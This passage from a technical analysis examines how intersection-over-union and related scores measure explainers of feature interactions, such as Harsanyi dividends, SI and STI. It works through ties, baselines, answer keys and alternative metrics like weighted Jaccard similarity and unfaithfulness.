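A wrong pattern lowers the score's numerator and raises its denominator. A single mistake reduces the score by 2/(m + 1), which is 0.67 when m = 2, 0.50 when m = 3 and 0.18 when m = 10. The table shows the score after one, two and three mistakes.

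| m | One wrong | Two wrong | Three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The same number of mistakes therefore gives very different scores on functions with few patterns and functions with many, so a tester should publish the values of m along with the average. Random guessing scores close to zero. With eight variables there are 255 non-empty sets, so three random guesses at three patterns score less than 0.01 on average.

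### Ties and other awkward cases

Many test functions give all their patterns the same effect, so ties are common. Consider $x_1x_2$ OR $x_2x_3x_4$ OR $x_3x_5$ with every input at 1. Ren and colleagues' key has three patterns, one per clause, but the formula has seven dividends of equal absolute size. Which three of them make up the top-m depends on how the program orders tied sets:

- If smaller sets come first, the top three are exactly the three clauses, and the IoU is 1.
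- If larger sets come first, none of the clauses is in the top three, and the IoU is 0.
- If the program numbers the sets in binary, with variable 1 as the last digit, the top three are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the IoU is 0.5.

Ren and colleagues give no rule for ties in their description of the scoring. The safest choice is to average the score over all the ways of breaking the tie, which gives 0.30 here. Rounding the effects before sorting also helps, because two effects that should both equal 1 may differ in the sixteenth digit, and the program would then rank them by rounding error.

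The tester should remove the empty set before sorting. Its effect is the model's output with everything masked, and no answer key includes it. In the classifier with log-odds $-4 + 3x_1 + 3x_2$, the empty set has the strongest effect and would take a place in the top-m.

An input with no ground-truth patterns has an IoU of 0/0. The tester can leave such inputs out or count them as 1, but the choice can change the average score a lot. For the And-Or function above, about 80% of random inputs have no ground-truth patterns under Ren and colleagues' 0.5 threshold. An explainer that averages 0.5 on the other inputs would score 0.9 overall if the inputs without patterns counted as 1. It is better to leave them out and report how many inputs remain.

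Some explainers produce fewer than m non-zero effects. STI of order 2, for example, covers only single variables and pairs. Ten variables form 55 of these, but a function in the Add-Mul set can have up to 100 terms. Filling the empty places with zero-effect sets amounts to guessing. If the explainer instead returns a shorter list of r patterns, the formula becomes k/(m + r − k). If m = 3 and the explainer returns only two patterns, both correct, it then scores 0.67 instead of the 0.5 it would get by adding a wrong third pattern.

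Explainers that rely on sampling may also give a different answer on each run. Oh ran k-SII ten times on each of ten inputs to a random forest, each time with a new sample of the data rows that supply values for the masked variables. Oh compared the rankings of the pairs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.77 for k-SII and 1 for TreeSHAP-IQ, which does no sampling. The tester should run a method like k-SII several times and report both the average score and the spread.

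### The IoU results of Ren and colleagues

Ren and colleagues compared their explainer, which ranks sets by their Harsanyi dividends, with SI and with STI of orders 2 and 3. These are the average IoU scores:

| Test set | Model explained | SI | STI, k = 2 | STI, k = 3 | Harsanyi dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-Mul | the formulas | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Functions with sigmoid terms | the formulas | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
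| And-Or | trained five-layer network | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| And-Or | the same with skip connections | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The dividends had the highest average in every row, and STI of order 2 had the lowest. SI came close to the dividends on the sigmoid functions but was far behind on the Add-Mul set. On the trained networks, the dividends fell slightly short of a perfect score. An explainer would average 0.97 if it returned one wrong pattern out of three on 6% of the inputs and made no other mistakes. It could also average 0.97 by scoring perfectly on nine of the ten And-Or functions and 0.70 on the other. The published averages don't distinguish between these cases, so anyone who repeats the test should report a score for each function.

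### Scores that rank pairs or single interactions

Tests that don't use IoU often score an explainer by the share of its top m patterns that are correct, k/m. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) calls this R-precision, and Oh calls it precision@k. The 2018 paper trained complex models on data from four functions of continuous variables between −1 and 1, then ran several explainers at 20 random points in each of ten trials. Each function had only one true interaction, so an explainer scored 1 at a point if it ranked that interaction first and 0 otherwise. IoU would have given the same scores, because the two measures agree when m is 1.

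For larger m, IoU is the stricter measure. If p is the share of correct patterns, the IoU is p/(2 − p), so nine correct patterns out of ten give p = 0.9 but an IoU of 0.82. Conversely, p = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

The conversion is exact for a single input but not for an average. An explainer that gets everything right on half the inputs and everything wrong on the other half averages 0.5 on both measures, but the formula converts an IoU of 0.5 to a p of 0.67. Applied to an average IoU, the formula gives the highest possible average p. STI of order 2 had an average IoU of 0.27 on the Add-Mul set, so it got at most 43% of its patterns right on average.

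Other scores use the whole ranking instead of only its top. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so random rankings score 0.5. AUC penalizes a near miss much less than precision@k does. If one of 28 pairs is true and the explainer ranks it second, precision@k is 0 but the AUC is 26/27, or 0.96. On Oh's neural networks, k-SII beat Oh's own method by 9 points in precision@k but by only 3 points in AUC (0.988 against 0.955).

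*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) used AUC on four functions of 40 variables. All four include a plain sum. One adds products of pairs of variables to it, and the other three add two ANDs, each true only when its variables take specified values.

| Method | Products of pairs | Two ANDs of 20 variables | The same, with other values required in one AND | ANDs of 3 and 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
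| Two-way ANOVA (a classical statistical test) | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Neural Interaction Detection (uses a network's weights) | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| SI | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| STI | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ArchDetect (the paper's own method) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

SI and STI scored perfectly on products of pairs but no better than chance on the ANDs. Only ArchDetect ranked the pairs correctly for all four functions. The score measures how well an explainer ranks pairs, so an AND of 20 variables counts as 190 separate pairs. An explainer can therefore get a perfect score without reporting that the 20 variables form one pattern.

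### The share of correctly grouped operations

Zhang, Xie and colleagues scored groupings instead of lists of patterns. They checked each operation in the formula separately, except additions. An operation counted as correct if the explainer grouped or separated its variables as the true grouping does.

For example, the run {2, 3, 4, 5} in $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) OR ($x_4$ AND $x_5$) OR $x_6$ OR $x_7$ contains two ANDs with an OR between them. An explainer that puts all four variables in one group gets both ANDs right and the OR wrong, or two operations out of three. Random groupings score about 0.5 because each operation is a choice between joining and separating.

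These are the results:

| Method | Addition-Multiplication | AND-OR | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Groups based on pairwise SHAP interactions | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Groups based on an importance score for single variables | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.846 |
| Zhang, Xie and colleagues' explainer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The pairwise SHAP baseline merges variables whose SHAP interaction value is above zero. This value is closely related to SI for pairs. On the AND-OR functions, the baseline got four operations in a thousand wrong, compared with one in a thousand for the new explainer. The importance baseline did little better than chance on the AND-OR functions, although it was perfect on the Addition-Multiplication functions.

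### Interaction trees and the limit on F1

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used recall and F1 to score the trees their explainer built for the 2,048 functions. Each function divides a row of 11 variables into groups. Recall is the share of the true groups that appear as branches in the tree, and precision is the share of the tree's branches that are true groups. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The figures below are percentages.

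| Method | F1, AND first | F1, OR first | F1, average | Recall, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' tree | 45.02 | 45.62 | 45.32 | 97.77 |
| Join the pair with the largest SHAP interaction | 46.02 | 0.00 | 23.01 | 49.90 |
| Join the pair with the largest absolute SHAP interaction | 29.77 | 29.74 | 29.76 | 61.25 |
| HEDGE (splits the whole row step by step) | 46.02 | 0.00 | 23.01 | 49.90 |
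| Random tree | – | – | 13.18 | 27.78 |
| Tree that adds variables one by one from the left, or from the right | – | – | 8.35 | 18.07 |

An F1 of 45% is better than it looks, because the explainer could not have reached 100%. Its tree is binary, and the true tree usually is not. Joining 11 variables into a binary tree takes ten steps, each of which creates a branch. The last branch is always the whole row, which the score evidently ignores, so nine branches count. If the function has four groups of two or more variables, at most four of those nine branches can be right, so precision cannot exceed 4/9. Even with perfect recall, F1 then cannot exceed 8/13, or about 62%.

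The average limit over all 1,024 ways to cut the row is 46.02%. The average counts two cuts as zero because they leave nothing to find, one with all 11 variables in a single group and one with every variable on its own. Because of these two zeros, the average limit on recall is 1,022/1,024, or 99.80%.

The SHAP baseline and HEDGE both reached 46.02% on the AND-first functions, with a recall of 99.80%, but found no groups on the OR-first functions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' tree did slightly worse on the AND-first functions, but it averaged 45.32% over both halves, only 0.7 points below the limit.

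## What an intersection-over-union score does and does not show

A word tree that scores 45% on Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' functions is nearly perfect, because the best possible average there is 46%. Intersection-over-union (IoU) scores also need context, even though they always run from 0 to 1. On some functions algebra guarantees a score of 1, and on others an explainer that makes no mistakes averages little more than 0.5.

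### When a perfect score is guaranteed

*Towards Axiomatic, Hierarchical, and Symbolic Explanation for Deep Models* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) is an early version of the paper that compared dividends with SI and STI. It reports an average IoU of 1.0000 for the dividends on the Add-Mul functions, over 100 functions with 200 inputs each.

The result was predictable without testing those 20,000 inputs, because a sum of different products has non-zero dividends only for the sets of variables that form its terms. For $x_1 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6$ with every input at 1, four of the 63 non-empty sets have a dividend of 1 and the other 59 have a dividend of exactly 0, so the IoU is 1. A lower score on any such function would mean that the program or the answer key contains a mistake.

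The test therefore checks the program, but it misses some mistakes. An Add-Mul function outputs 0 when every variable is masked, so a program that omits the fully masked output still gets every dividend right. On a classifier whose log-odds are −4 when every variable is masked, the same program would get every dividend wrong by 4. A program that always masks with zeros, whatever baseline value the user sets, would also score 1.

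The guarantee is a merit of the dividend. SI and STI are exact formulas too, but on the same functions SI averaged 0.61 and STI of order 2 averaged 0.27. However, the evidence for the dividend here is the proof, which also covers all the sums of products that nobody tested. The experiment only adds that the program agrees with the proof.

In the functions with sigmoid terms, the declared patterns are only approximately ANDs, so a leftover effect could in principle outrank a weak true pattern. The average score for these functions was also 1.0000, so this happened almost never, if at all.

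### Rivals that measure something else

SI and STI lose points in these tests even when they compute their own quantities perfectly. Consider the function

$$x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_4 + x_1x_2x_5$$

with every input at 1. The key has three patterns, all triples.

| Set | Dividend | SI | STI, k = 2 | STI, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}, each | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
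| {1} and {2}, each | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} and the five similar pairs, each | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| {3}, {4} and {5}, each | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

STI of order 2 assigns nothing to triples, so it scores 0 however well it works. SI ranks {1, 2} first because that pair receives half the effect of each of the three triples. Five sets tie for the remaining two places, each with a value of 1. SI's highest possible IoU is 2/4 = 0.5, when both places go to triples. If the program breaks the tie at random, SI's average IoU is 0.27.

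SI's score depends on how many terms share the same variables. Without the third term, {1, 2} gets a value of 1 and ties with the two remaining triples. With only one term, SI ranks the triple first and scores 1. When terms have equal coefficients and share no variables, SI always finds them, because a smaller set gets at most half the effect of the pattern that contains it. This probably explains why SI averaged 0.99 on the functions with sigmoid terms, whose published examples share no variables between terms, and 0.61 on the Add-Mul functions, where terms often share variables.

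The pair {1, 2} isn't an error in SI's output, either. Masking $x_1$ or $x_2$ lowers the output from 3 to 0, while masking any other variable lowers it only to 2. Someone with time to investigate only one pair should choose {1, 2}, even though its dividend is 0.

A designer can also write a key that favours methods limited to pairs. One of Oh's test functions is $10x_1x_2x_3$, and its key lists the three pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. With a baseline of 0, the dividends assign the whole effect to the triple and 0 to every pair. All 28 possible pairs therefore tie, and a top three picked at random would be 11% correct on average. Under the rule that Ren and colleagues use, the key is {1, 2, 3}, so the dividends score 1 and any method limited to pairs scores 0.

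The comparison is still useful to someone considering SI for finding the terms of a formula, because it shows that SI's ranking doesn't provide a list of those terms. It isn't evidence that SI misdescribes a model, and the size of the gap depends largely on how much overlap the designer put into the functions.

### When a correct explainer scores badly

The function $x_1x_2$ OR $x_3x_4$ has three dividends of equal size when every input is 1: +1 on {1, 2}, +1 on {3, 4} and −1 on all four variables. If the key has one pattern per clause, then m is 2 and the explainer must pick two of the three tied sets. The pair that matches the key scores 1, and each of the other two pairs, which contain one clause and the four-variable set, scores 1/3. An explainer that computes every dividend correctly and breaks ties at random therefore averages (1 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 5/9, or about 0.56.

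A trained network can break this tie. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are −4 when neither clause is true and 4 when exactly one is, so each clause has an effect of 8. The effect of the four-variable set then depends on the network's confidence when both clauses are true. It equals the log-odds in that case, minus 4 for each clause on its own, plus the −4 for neither.

| Log-odds when both clauses are true | Effect of {1, 2, 3, 4} | IoU |
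|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9 | 1/3 |
| 4 | −8 | 5/9 on average |
| 6 | −6 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 |

All four networks label every input correctly. If a network is a little more confident when both clauses are true, the four-variable set ranks third and the explainer scores 1. If the network is a little less confident in that case, the set ranks first and the explainer scores 1/3, even though its explanation of the network is correct.

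Networks are probably more confident when both clauses are true. A network that detects each clause separately and adds the results will behave this way. Ren and colleagues explain the log-odds of their classifiers, so this may be a large part of why their And-Or networks scored so well.

An explainer that computes the formula's dividends exactly would average 0.76 on the published example, $x_1x_2$ OR $x_2x_3x_4$ OR $x_3x_5$, over inputs that have at least one pattern in the key. This assumes that inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the baseline is 0, and ties are broken at random. The label counts a variable as true above 0, but a clause enters the key only if all its variables exceed 0.5. Of the inputs that have at least one pattern in the key, 65% have a single non-zero dividend, and the explainer scores 1 on them. On the other 35%, two or three clauses are true, their dividends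 tie, and the explainer averages 0.33.

The networks scored 0.97 and 0.98. If the other nine functions are similar to this one, an explainer does much better on a network that has learned the formula imperfectly than on the formula itself. This is because such a network is more confident when several clauses are true and reacts more strongly to a variable at 1.5 than to one at 0.1, and the key assumes both behaviors.

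No single key is correct for both the formula and every network that computes the right labels, even if the key includes all the formula's dividends, among them the −1 on the four-variable set. With that key, the explainer scores 1 on the formula $x_1x_2$ OR $x_3x_4$ and on the network with log-odds of 6. But on the network with log-odds of 12, the four-variable set has an effect of 0, so an irrelevant set takes third place and the score falls to 2/4 = 0.5. A tester who uses networks has to derive the key from each network's outputs, or train the network to reproduce the formula's values as well as its labels.

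### The explainer doesn't have to know where to stop

In these tests, the tester counts the patterns in the answer key and keeps that many of the explainer's answers. Someone explaining a real network doesn't know how many patterns there are. Oh's precision@k also uses the true count, because k is the number of pairs that truly interact.

For the network with log-odds of −4, 4 and 6, the score depends on how many sets are kept. Three sets have effects of 8, 8 and −6, and every other set has an effect of 0. If the tester keeps the two strongest, the IoU is 1. But a user who doesn't know that the correct number is two would see three strong patterns and keep all three, for an IoU of 2/3.

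A fixed rule doesn't help here. In a separate analysis, Ren and colleagues keep the smallest number of patterns that explain more than 70% of the effects. To get this percentage, they add up the absolute effects of the patterns they keep, then divide by that sum plus whatever part of the output's total change those patterns leave unexplained. In this network, the output rises by 10, from −4 to 6:

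| Patterns kept | Sum of absolute effects | Unexplained change | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 80% |
| 8, 8 | 16 | 10 − 16 = −6 | 73% |
| 8, 8, −6 | 22 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 100% |

The 70% rule stops after one pattern, which gives an IoU of 1/2. With a cut-off of 80% or more, it continues to three patterns. No cut-off returns exactly two, because adding the second pattern lowers the percentage.

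Chen and colleagues define a pattern as any set whose effect exceeds a threshold. When they compared two runs on a BERT network, they chose the threshold so that each list had 100 patterns. This made the lists easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many patterns the network uses.

Fixing m is meant to make the comparison fair. SI spreads the effect of one pattern over all its subsets, so a threshold that suits dividends would give SI a very long list. If every list has the same length, the test compares only the rankings. This is a good reason to fix m when comparing explainers, but someone using one on a real network also needs to know whether its list includes the right number of sets. For dividends on an Add-Mul formula it does, because every false set has a dividend of exactly 0, but on a trained network nearly all sets have some effect.

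A simple check is to include a function with no interactions. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) does this to test localized CBFI, a method that separates what each variable contributes alone from what it contributes through interactions. One of the paper's five test functions is a plain sum of the variables, so the method should find no interactions. The paper also reports that the method's interaction signal disappears on inputs where another function behaves like a sum.

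A score based on the top m interactions can't include the plain sum, which has no interactions, so m would be 0. *Beyond feature attribution* explains a random forest trained on the data, and Oh found that forests trained on purely additive data learn small interactions. An explainer that reports a weak interaction in such a forest may therefore be right. Running the explainer on the sum itself avoids this problem.

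### Signs, sizes and near misses

An IoU score counts two sets as matching if they contain the same variables, regardless of the effects assigned to them. For $3x_1 - 2x_2x_3 - x_3x_4x_5 + 5x_4x_6$ with every input at 1, an explainer that returned the effects 3, 2, 1 and 5 for the four terms would score 1. It would also report that $x_2$ and $x_3$ together raise the output, when they lower it.

A programmer can easily make such an error. The dividend formula multiplies each output by $(-1)^{|S| - |S'|}$. If a programmer writes $|S'|$ as the exponent instead, every set with an odd number of variables gets the wrong sign, but the IoU doesn't change. Ren and colleagues did check the sizes of effects on their functions with coefficients. They compared the true and computed effects using the similarity score they had used for pairs of networks, and got 1.00. But that score also uses absolute values,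 so a program with this error would get 1.00 too.

The sizes can also be badly wrong. With the wrong baseline value of 1 for both variables, Ren, Zhou and colleagues' function $w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ appears to have strong effects for {p} and {q} as well as for {p, q}, its only true pattern. The effect of {p, q} is six times too large, but it is still the strongest, so the IoU is 1. The score would reveal the wrong baseline only if the tester didn't fix m.

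IoU is also strict about the variables themselves. If the true pattern is {1, 2, 3, 4}, an explainer that answers {1, 2, 3} gets 0, and so does one that answers {5, 6}. This seems unfair, because the first answer is nearly right. With six variables, one can compare how well each answer predicts the function's output on the 64 masked inputs, assuming that the pattern has an effect of 1:

| Answer | Masked inputs with a wrong prediction |
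|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4 |
| no pattern | 4 |
| {5, 6} | 18 |

The answer {1, 2, 3} is much better than {5, 6}, but IoU gives both a score of 0. Still, {1, 2, 3} is no better than reporting no pattern at all, because it wrongly predicts an effect on the four inputs where variables 1, 2 and 3 are present and variable 4 is masked. This strict scoring is reasonable if the test is about the exact condition that produces an effect. If the user only wants to know which variables to look at, a score of 0 for {1, 2, 3} is misleading.

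### Inputs with no true pattern

The threshold of 0.5 leaves the key of Ren and colleagues' example function empty for most normally distributed inputs, and nearly all the others have a single pattern:

| Patterns in the key | Share of all inputs | Share of inputs with a pattern | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.5% | – | 0/0 |
| one | 17.4% | 89% | 0 or 1 |
| two | 1.9% | 10% | 0, 0.33 or 1 |
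| three | 0.3% | 1% | 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 |

Ren and colleagues don't state how they scored inputs with an empty key, but unless the other nine functions are very different from this one, they must have left these inputs out or drawn only inputs that had at least one pattern. Scoring them as 1 would have given every explainer an average of at least 0.80 on a function like this, but STI of order 2 averaged 0.35 on the five-layer networks. Scoring them as 0 would have limited every average to at most 0.20, but the dividends averaged 0.97.

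Of the 1,000 training samples scored per network, only about 195 would then have counted for this function. About 174 of these have a single pattern in the key, so the score mostly measures whether the explainer ranks that pattern first. Only about three have all three clauses in the key. The longest clause, {2, 3, 4}, is in the key for about 29 inputs, and an explainer that could never find it might still average 0.88.

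A method can score fairly well even without looking at the input. If it always answered {1, 2}, then {3, 5}, then {2, 3, 4}, and the tester kept as many of these as the key contains, it would average 0.48 on this function. A method that gives one ranking for the whole data set could produce such a list. The average of 0.35 for STI of order 2 is therefore lower than a fixed list can achieve. STI of order 2 can't name triples, but that doesn't explain the low average, since it could still have reached 0.88 here. The cause might be functions with longer clauses, or the many small effects in a network, which STI of order 2 adds to its pairs.

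A tester can avoid most of this by choosing the inputs deliberately. For example, the tester can draw the same number of inputs for each possible key, so that the test of all three clauses at once doesn't rest on 3 inputs out of 195. This makes the average less representative of random inputs, but random normal noise isn't a natural population, so the average doesn't need to represent it.

### A baseline on the threshold

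Normally distributed inputs cause another difficulty. For tabular data, Ren and colleagues start with each variable's average as its baseline value, then adjust it within a small range to shorten the list of patterns. They don't give the baseline for the And-Or set. If they started from the average there too, they set masked variables to about 0, where the label switches and a trained network's output is probably intermediate.

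Suppose a network trained on the example function gives, at any masked input, a probability equal to the share of nearby points with the label 1. With everything masked, this share is the same as for random inputs, because the label depends only on which variables are positive. If variables 1 and 2 are well above 0 and the rest are masked, the results are:

| Variables kept | Probability | Effect | Log-odds | Effect |
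|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| {1} | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| {2} | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| {1, 2} | 1.00 | 0.16 | 4 | 2.58 |

The last log-odds value should strictly be infinite, because the label is 1 at every nearby point. A real network gives some large finite number, and the table uses 4.

If the explainer runs on the probability, variable 2 alone ranks above the true pattern {1, 2}, and with m = 1 the score is 0. If it runs on the log-odds, with the same network and masked inputs, {1, 2} ranks well above either variable alone, and the score is probably 1. So the high scores on the And-Or networks are compatible with a baseline on the threshold, but they may depend on using log-odds as the output. A tester who repeats the experiment with probabilities could get a much lower score for a good explainer.

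### A score below 1 on a trained network

The early version of the paper includes a comparison that the later version omits. Ren and colleagues used the same ten And-Or functions to relabel a real data set of features from television news broadcasts. They then trained the same kinds of network and scored the explainer as before.

| Inputs | Five-layer network | The same with skip connections |
|---|---|---|
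| Random normal values | 0.976 | 0.979 |
| Television news features | 0.818 | 0.819 |

The explainer and the functions were the same in both rows, so the change in inputs must have caused the drop. Ren and colleagues again attributed the drop to the networks rather than to their method.

This is plausible because features of real broadcasts are probably correlated, so a network can replace one variable with another and still predict the label. But the drop could have other causes. If real features are skewed, a threshold of 0.5 leaves a different number of patterns in the key. The average may also be a poor baseline value for a skewed feature, which would be a fault in the explainer's setup.

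The score alone can't distinguish between these causes, because the answer key describes the data-generating process, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call it, and not the model. Comparing each network's outputs with the formula's on the masked inputs would have shown whether the networks were responsible.

The two networks' scores in each row are almost identical, which weakly suggests that the problem didn't come from one unlucky training run. The similarity doesn't show which of the remaining causes is responsible, because both networks learned from the same data and the tester scored both with the same key.

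### Reading a high score

A high score on a formula means different things for different explainers. If the explainer computes dividends exactly and the formula is a sum of products, a high score shows that the program works, though errors in signs or in the handling of the baseline may not affect it. If the explainer estimates its effects by sampling, a high score is evidence that it took enough samples, because the algebra doesn't guarantee that a few hundred are enough. A high score is also evidence that an explainer works if it learns its own baseline values or chooses between AND and OR patterns, since it could have chosen badly.

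On a trained network, a high score is evidence about both the network and the explainer. Suppose each key has one pattern out of 255 possible sets, and the average score is 0.97. If the network had learned a different pattern, a good explainer would report that one and score 0. An explainer could still score 1 by mistakenly reporting the declared set, but this is very rare unless the two errors are related. So the network's strongest pattern matched the key on roughly 97% of the inputs or more, and the explainer correctly reported the network's strongest pattern on roughly 97% or more.

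The errors can be related, though. An explainer biased toward short lists of small sets will tend to return patterns like those a designer writes down, even when the network uses something more complicated. In that case, a high score is partly due to the explainer's bias matching the designer's preference for simple patterns.

Even without such a bias, the result covers only the top m places. In the network with effects of 8, 8 and −6, an explainer can score 1 without mentioning a third pattern that is nearly as strong. A tester may conclude that the declared patterns are among the strongest in the network, but not that they are the only ones.

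### Reading a low score

Suppose the tester has checked the key against the formula's output on every masked input, the explainer uses the same baseline, no effects are tied, and the explainer claims to measure the same quantity as the key. A score below 1 on a single input then proves that the explainer made an error on that input. If the explainer measures another quantity, as SI does, a low score shows only that this quantity doesn't match the terms of the formula.

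On a trained network, a low score proves much less. If each key has one pattern, an average of 0.82 means that on 18% of the inputs the explainer's strongest set was not the declared one. All of these mismatches could occur because the network learned something else and the explainer described it correctly, or all of them could be the explainer's errors. The key could also be responsible for some. The score alone therefore doesn't establish the explainer's accuracy or how many of the mismatches came from the network.

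## Measures to report beside intersection over union

IoU compares two lists of sets, so it ignores the sizes of the effects and everything below the top m. Other measures can account for these, but the best explainer may depend on the measure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored six explainers on black-and-white silhouettes of birds, where the true importance of a wing or a beak was the change in the network's output when they removed it. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, had the lowest overlap between true and estimated importance, at 0.29 compared with 0.38 for the best explainer. But it scored highest on a measure of ranking, at 0.93, while four of the others scored between 0.50 and 0.57.

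### Sizes and signs: weighted Jaccard similarity

The score that Ren and colleagues used to compare pairs of networks is the weighted Jaccard similarity. In a test, it compares the true effect $w_S$ of every set with the estimated effect $\hat w_S$:

$$J = \frac{\sum_S \min(|w_S|, |\hat w_S|)}{\sum_S \max(|w_S|, |\hat w_S|)}.$$

This measure is 1 if every effect size is right, and 0.5 if the explainer finds the right patterns but doubles every effect. The average of 1.00 that Ren and colleagues got on sums of products follows from algebra, as does their IoU of 1.

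The measure is more useful when something has gone wrong, as with the baseline value of 1 for both variables of $(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at $x_p = 3$, $x_q = 4$:

| Set | True effect | Estimated effect | Smaller size | Larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| {p} | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| {q} | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| {p, q} | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| total | | | 1 | 15 |

The IoU is still 1, but J is 1/15, or 0.07.

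The tester can compare the positive and negative parts of the effects separately to catch sign errors that absolute values hide. If a set's true and reported effects are +3 and −3, it adds 0 to the numerator and 6 to the denominator. For the program that reverses the sign of every set with an odd number of variables, the signed version on $3x_1 - 2x_2x_3 - x_3x_4x_5 + 5x_4x_6$ is 7/15, or about 0.47, while the ordinary J is 1.

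A low J can also come from many tiny errors. Suppose a function of eight variables has three patterns, each with an effect of 1. An explainer gets all three exactly right but gives each of the other 252 non-empty sets of variables an effect of 0.02. J is then 3/8.04, or 0.37. One false pattern with an effect of 5.04 would produce the same score but would mislead a user far more.

The empty set can inflate the score too. If a classifier's log-odds are −4 with everything masked, an explainer that gets this constant right but misses the only pattern, whose effect is 1, scores 4/5. It is better to leave the empty set out of J and report its error separately.

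### Error on masked inputs

An explanation made of effects also predicts the model's output on every masked input, by adding the effects of all the sets that remain unmasked. Ren and colleagues call the average squared error of these predictions "unfaithfulness":

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N}\Big[v(x_S) - \sum_{S' \subseteq S} \hat w_{S'}\Big]^2.$$

They report errors of about $10^{-11}$ for their own explainer on networks trained on television news and census records, and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ on bicycle rentals. The other methods' errors on the same networks range from 35 to 580 million.

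The near-zero values follow from the theorem that all $2^n$ dividends together reproduce every masked output of any network. The square root of $10^{-11}$ is about three millionths, which is probably rounding error.

For the same reason, the unfaithfulness is 0 in the example with the wrong baseline, although J is 0.07.

The competing methods' large errors also need careful interpretation. The table shows each method's error on $x_1x_2x_3$, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, beside the published figure for the television news network with skip connections.

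| Explanation | Error on $x_1x_2x_3$ | Error on the news network |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| STI, k = 3 | 0 | 252 |
| STI, k = 2 | 0.04 | 236 |
| no patterns at all | 0.13 | – |
| Shapley values | 0.21 | 131 |
| SI | 1.33 | 5,599 |

SI does worse than an empty explanation. It assigns 1 to the triple, 1/2 to each pair and 1/3 to each variable, so the sum for the unmasked input is 3.5 instead of 1. SI's values were not designed to be summed this way.

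Another problem with Ren and colleagues' formula for single-variable methods is that it omits the output on the fully masked input. For log-odds of $-4 + 3x_1 + 3x_2$, the Shapley values are 3 and 3, which completely describe how the variables act. The formula still gives them an error of 16, because every prediction is off by 4. A fair comparison adds the constant $-4$ back to each prediction.

Unfaithfulness becomes informative when the explainer may keep only a few patterns, because the error then measures the contribution of the omitted patterns. The earlier classifier for $x_1x_2$ OR $x_3x_4$, with log-odds of −4, 4 and 6, has dividends of 8 on each clause, −6 on all four variables and −4 on the empty set. The table always includes the empty set and adds the other patterns in order of strength. $R^2$ is 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the masked outputs.

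| Patterns kept | Squared error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30.25 | −0.77 |
| one clause | 12.25 | 0.28 |
| both clauses | 2.25 | 0.87 |
| both clauses and the four-variable set | 0 | 1 |

The error falls with every added pattern, whereas the "share explained" behind the 70% rule gets worse at the second clause because it uses only the unmasked input. A curve of $R^2$ against the number of patterns is therefore better to report, and unlike the raw error, $R^2$ does not depend on the units of the output.

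Even this curve gives too little weight to long patterns. Leaving out a pattern of k variables with effect w causes an error only on the masked inputs that keep all k variables, so omitting that pattern alone gives a mean squared error of $w^2/2^k$. For an effect of 1, this is 0.5 for a single variable but only 0.03 for a set of five. Ren and colleagues shorten their lists by repeatedly dropping the pattern whose removal raises the error least, so they tend to drop long patterns first. A tester who cares about long clauses should report separately how many the explainer found.

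### Other cut-offs, and the largest false effect

At the top m, precision and recall are equal, since both lists have the same length. They separate once the tester varies the cut-off, as a user who doesn't know m has to do. Suppose an explainer gives three true patterns effects of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, and its strongest false patterns have effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05:

| Smallest effect kept | Patterns kept | Precision | Recall |
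|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.08 | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The IoU is 0.5, but with eight variables the AUROC is 0.997, because only two of the 252 false sets rank above the weakest true pattern. AUROC makes almost any explainer look good when nearly all the candidates are false. Average precision, the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the true patterns, is 0.87 here and is much more sensitive to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

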